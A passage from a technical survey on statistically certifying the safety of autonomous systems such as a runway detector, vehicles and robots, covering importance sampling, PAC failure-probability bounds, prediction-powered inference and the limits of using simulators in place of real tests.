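Adding some random draws makes the estimate correct on average, but the estimate from a single campaign is usually still wrong. If a tenth of the 1,000 tests come from the operational distribution, the chance that one of them lands in the second region is about 1%. That failure would have a weight of 10 and raise the estimate to about 1%, far above the true value. In the other 99% of campaigns, the tester would still report about one in a million.

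Bayesian safety validation, a method from Moss and colleagues, divides its simulations equally among three acquisition rules to avoid missing failure regions. One explores points that are uncertain and likely to occur in use, another refines the predicted border of the failure region, and the third samples predicted failures according to how often they would occur.

The method was used to test a neural network that detects runways in camera images. A flight simulator generated the images for different distances and approach angles, and a failure was a missed runway. The network failed in 571 of 999 simulations. Its estimated failure probability was 0.58%, so the same number of random draws would have produced about six failures. The estimate settled after just over 400 simulations.

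For a deterministic simulator like this one, the estimate comes from the surrogate, not from the weighted simulation results. Moss and colleagues lay a 500-by-500 grid over the two inputs and compute the share of the operational probability on points where the surrogate predicts a failure. This weights the grid points correctly but does not correct errors in the surrogate. On three artificial problems with known answers, the estimates were within 1% of the true values after 999 simulations.

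Another of their experiments shows how much the results depend on exploration. The input space contained two separate square failure regions, and each version of the method had 90 simulations. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Acquisition rules | Simulations that failed | Error relative to the true probability |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration only | 4% | 4% |
| Border refinement only | 41% | 94% |
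| Sampling predicted failures only | 71% | 22% |
| All three | 30% | 4% |

Refining borders alone found nearly ten times as many failures as exploration alone, but its estimate was off by 94%. The search probably concentrated on one square and missed the other. A tester who judged the campaign by the number of failures found would have trusted the wrong estimate.

An ordinary random sample can check such an estimate. If the runway detector's failure rate is 0.58%, it should miss the runway in about 17 of 3,000 random simulations. A much larger number would suggest that the surrogate had missed a failure region. The check is worth running here because Moss and colleagues report that their method was supplementing the certification work for an autonomous cargo aircraft.

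### Upper bounds from weighted tests

A safety claim needs an upper bound on the failure probability that holds even if the surrogate is poor. In *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) warn that importance sampling can dangerously underestimate failure probabilities in black-box systems without any diagnostic revealing the error. Their method trains a neural network to recognise the failure region and centres the sampling distribution on that region's most probable points. The tester then calculates bounds on the failure probability instead of relying on a single estimate.

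*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020), an earlier paper on the method, explains that the upper bound is tight if the network is flexible enough to fit the failure region, and too high but still correct otherwise. The method requires the learned region to contain all the real failures. Samples alone cannot guarantee this, because a failure may lie where no sample landed, so the certificate also needs an assumption about the shape of the failure region.

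Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, avoid that assumption by including random draws. Each test comes from the operational distribution with probability a and otherwise from a region where a Gaussian process predicts failures. The density of this mixture is at least a times the operational density everywhere, so no weight can exceed 1/a. With probability at least 1 − δ,

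p ≤ p̂ + √(2V ln(2/δ)/n) + 7 ln(2/δ) / (3a(n − 1)),

where V is the sample variance of the weighted results. (The theorem as printed extends the square root over the last term, but the proof gives this version.) This is a PAC guarantee, and it holds however bad the surrogate is.

The last term allows for regions the tests missed. In the example with 1,000 tests, a tenth of them random, the estimate was usually about one in a million, but the upper bound at 95% confidence would be 8.6%, so those tests can rule out little.

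If no test fails, only the last term remains. For 10,000 tests with a = 0.5, it equals 17 in 10,000, nearly three times the bound of 6 in 10,000 from the coin-flip argument. A tester who expects no failures should therefore use the coin-flip bound, which also remains valid if the search adapts throughout the campaign. The bound of Dietrich and colleagues requires independent draws from one fixed mixture, so the tester must stop updating the surrogate before the counted tests begin. The tester must also choose which bound to use before seeing the results.

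The weighted bound is more useful when failures do occur. Dietrich and colleagues tested a simulated quadrotor that had to stay within a range of heights, drawing 15% of a million tests from the surrogate's region. At 99.9999% confidence, their bound on the failure rate was 1.38%, compared with 1.43% for a million purely random tests. The true rate, estimated from 100 million random tests, was about 1.37%. By their formula, even a perfect surrogate would give a bound of about 1.39% on average with this mixture, so the reported bound was slightly lower than expected by chance. The surrogate's region missed some failures, but the random draws could still reach them.

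In the second example, a car had to brake behind another vehicle, and the failure probability was 0.845%. With n tests, the gap between the bound and the true value shrank roughly in proportion to 1/n, compared with 1/√n for random tests alone. Ten times as many tests therefore cut the gap to about a tenth, rather than about a third.

Both examples have failure probabilities near 1 in 100. Certifying a failure probability of one in a million at 95% confidence requires more than 8.6 million tests for the last term alone, whereas random testing needs about 3 million if none fails. Importance sampling can estimate a very small probability with few simulations, but proving that no larger failure region remains undiscovered still takes millions.

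### Correcting predictions with a random sample

The tester can also let the surrogate predict the result at every point and use random simulations to measure its errors. Let s(x) be 1 where the surrogate predicts a failure and 0 elsewhere, and let y(x) be the simulator's actual result, coded in the same way. Then

p = average of s + average of (y − s),

with both averages taken over the operational distribution. The first is the failure probability according to the surrogate. The tester can calculate it almost exactly, because millions of predictions cost little. The second average is the correction, which the tester estimates from n random simulations.

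This method is called *prediction-powered inference*. Its estimate is correct on average for any surrogate, as long as the tester fixes the surrogate before drawing the random sample. If the surrogate misses half the failures, the first average is too low and the second makes up the difference.

A poor surrogate makes the estimate less precise. Suppose the true failure probability is 1% and the tester runs 10,000 random simulations. The good surrogate in the table finds 90% of the failures and raises false alarms in 0.1% of conditions. The useless one predicts a failure in a randomly chosen 10% of conditions.

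| Surrogate | Standard deviation of the estimate | Random simulations for the same precision without a surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 percentage points | 10,000 |
| Good | 0.045 percentage points | 49,500 |
| Useless | 0.32 percentage points | 990 |

The useless surrogate wastes about nine-tenths of the simulations, although the estimate is still right on average. *Control variates* avoid most of this loss by multiplying the predictions by a factor β in both averages. If the predictions are unrelated to the results, the best β is zero and the surrogate drops out. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, show that with the best β the variance of the estimate is

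(1/n) (1 − ρ² k/(k + n)) Var(y),

where k is the number of extra predictions and ρ is the correlation between predictions and results. With unlimited predictions, a correlation of 0.9 removes 81% of the variance, but a correlation of 0.1 removes only 1%.

If 3,000 random simulations all pass, the upper bound on the failure probability is about 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. A surrogate that also predicts no failures does not lower this bound, because accurate predictions reduce uncertainty only about failures the surrogate recognises.

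Control variates can also badly understate uncertainty when every sampled test passes. Luo and colleagues calculate the width of the confidence interval from the sample variance, which in that case is zero, so the method would give a failure probability of exactly 0 with no uncertainty. They developed the method for average performance and leave rare, severe outcomes to future work.

### A simulator as a surrogate for the real system

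Sim2Val treats the simulator as the cheap model and the real system as the expensive one. A real failure can occur either in a condition where the simulator also shows a failure or in one where the simulator shows a pass. The probability of the first case is at most the simulated failure probability, and the second is a disagreement between simulator and system. Therefore

real failure probability ≤ simulated failure probability + probability of disagreement.

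More simulations can reduce only the first term. To bound the second, the tester must draw conditions at random from the operational distribution and run each one both in the simulator and on the real system.

Suppose 3 million random simulations all pass, and 300 paired tests pass both in simulation and on the real system. Allowing each part an error rate of 2.5%, the simulated failure probability is at most 1.2 in a million and the probability that simulation and reality disagree is at most 1.2%. The real failure probability is then at most about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. But the zero-failure formula gives a slightly better bound of 1.0% from the 300 real tests alone, so the 3 million simulations do not strengthen the claim about the real system.

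It would take about 3 million real tests to support a real failure probability of one in a million, with or without the simulator. A tester who wants to rely on simulation instead needs another reason to believe that simulation and real tests disagree that rarely, such as a validated physical model. The two driving simulators in the SimFusion study disagreed in more than a fifth of scenarios, which is not encouraging.

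Simulation helps when real failures are fairly common and the simulator predicts them well. Suppose 30 of 300 real tests fail, and the simulator gives the same result in all 300. From the real tests alone, the failure probability is at most about 13%, at 95% confidence. The 300 matching results also limit the probability of disagreement to about 1%. If many more simulations show that the simulated failure probability is 10%, adding this 1% lowers the bound on the real failure probability to about 11%.

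In published studies, how far simulation reduces the number of real tests needed depends strongly on the correlation between simulated and real results. Luo and colleagues estimated how close a self-driving car comes on average to other vehicles at intersections. They used 138 real drives, a simulated reconstruction of each and 781 further simulations. The correlation was above 0.9, and the simulations cut the variance of the estimate by 83%. Without them, the same precision would have required 807 real drives.

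For a four-legged robot, the correlation between simulated and real speed errors was only 0.07, and 400 extra simulations reduced the variance by 0.3%. Luo and colleagues then trained a model to predict the real error from the simulated one and the commanded speed. This raised the correlation to 0.62, but the variance fell by only about 6% because training used 50 of the 200 paired tests.

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) use prediction-powered inference to evaluate a robot arm that picks up objects. Their method, SureSim, gives confidence intervals that are valid for small samples. They warn that control-variate intervals may be invalid when there are few tests, because the estimated variance can be too low.

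With 60 paired tests and a correlation of 0.72, adding 700 simulations narrowed the 90% confidence interval for the average score from 0.187 to 0.16. Without those simulations, the same narrowing would have taken over 25% more effort on the real robot, according to the paper's calculation of the trials saved. For a second control program, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving was over 20%. In tests of that program from easier starting positions only, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and simulation gave no benefit.

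Running more simulations narrows the interval only up to a point. In one check, Badithela and colleagues increased the number of simulations to 50,000, but the interval stopped narrowing after about 5,000. The remaining width came from uncertainty in the 60 paired comparisons.

SureSim's guarantee assumes that the paired and additional tests come from the same distribution. In the experiments, the real objects came from a collection of about 120, mostly toy kitchen items, while the additional simulated objects came from a separate digital library. Badithela and colleagues removed library objects that had no real counterpart, but this does not make the two distributions equal. If the library objects are easier to grasp, the interval can be wrong even though the formula is right. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applies the same statistical method to robot manipulation and also assumes that all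 the tests come from the same distribution.

### Betting on simulator predictions

*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (Mahboob, Chen and Weng, 2026) uses simulators to decide how much weight each real test gets in an average. Before a test, a collection of simulators predicts the average real result. The algorithm then places a notional bet that the next real result will lie on the same side of the running estimate as this prediction. The bet is large if the prediction is far from the running estimate and the simulated results vary little. After the test, the size of the bet becomes the weight of that result in the average.

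They prove that this weighted average is more accurate than an ordinary one exactly when it reduces the variance by more than the square of the bias it introduces. The simulators do not have to resemble the real system closely. In an experiment with a robot arm that moved a bucket to a target, the simulators were only invented probability distributions. With up to 30 real trials, most collections of these simulators still gave better estimates of the average placement error than the ordinary average did, but a deliberately skewed collection did not.

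The formula for the stakes suggests why. As the running estimate approaches the simulators' prediction, the stakes shrink and later tests hardly change the estimate. This improves accuracy if the prediction is close to the truth, but otherwise it can hold the estimate near a wrong value.

The algorithm also tracks how much money a gambler would have after placing these bets, starting with 1 unit. If the bets have no predictive advantage, the probability of finishing with 20 units or more is at most 5%. A large gain is therefore evidence that the simulators help predict the real results. Mahboob and colleagues caution that the size of the gain does not give the probability that the weighted estimate is better than the ordinary one.

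The paper proposing the betting method compares it with its own version of SureSim on a simulated humanoid robot, using a second simulation as the "real" system. With 30 "real" tests and 50 simulations, SureSim was less accurate than the ordinary average. With about 3,200 additional simulations, it roughly matched the betting method. The comparison covers only single estimates, but SureSim is mainly meant to provide valid confidence intervals, which the betting method does not offer.

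If every real test passes, betting cannot support a claim that failures are rare, because any weighted average of the failures is zero, whatever the simulators predicted.

### Searching for failures that the simulator misses

Disagreements limit what simulations can show, so a tester may want to search for them directly. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* describes a search that uses a system that is easy to test to find failures in a target system that is harder to test. A surrogate fitted to the target system's results predicts how severe a failure would be under each candidate condition. The method uses control variates to correct this prediction with the easier system's results from similar conditions. It then selects conditions that look dangerous and differ from those already tested.

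Under equal budgets, the method found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other guided searches. It was also compared with a search based on a Gaussian process on a real four-legged robot, in two runs of 30 tests each. About 20% of the new method's tests produced severe tracking errors, while none of the other search's tests did. In a robot-grasping task, the method found conditions where the robot picked up a can in the simulator but failed to do so in the target system, which takes more resources to run. Such disagreements make a simulated safety record misleading.

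The benefit again depended on the correlation. In a test of driving software, the correlation near failures was only about 0.15, and the results that needed less computation added little. In a test of vehicle detection with a correlation of about 0.5, they raised the share of tests that exposed a failure from 14% with the surrogate alone to 24%.

The search chooses conditions based on earlier results, so its count of disagreements can't be used to set an upper limit on the probability of disagreement. To get such a limit, the tester can reserve some of the real tests for random draws, as in a simulated campaign. If 15 of 30 real tests are random and none of those 15 finds a disagreement, the probability of disagreement could still be as high as 18%, at 95% confidence. With so few tests, the guided ones are probably more valuable, because engineers can learn from a single disagreement where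 the simulator is wrong.
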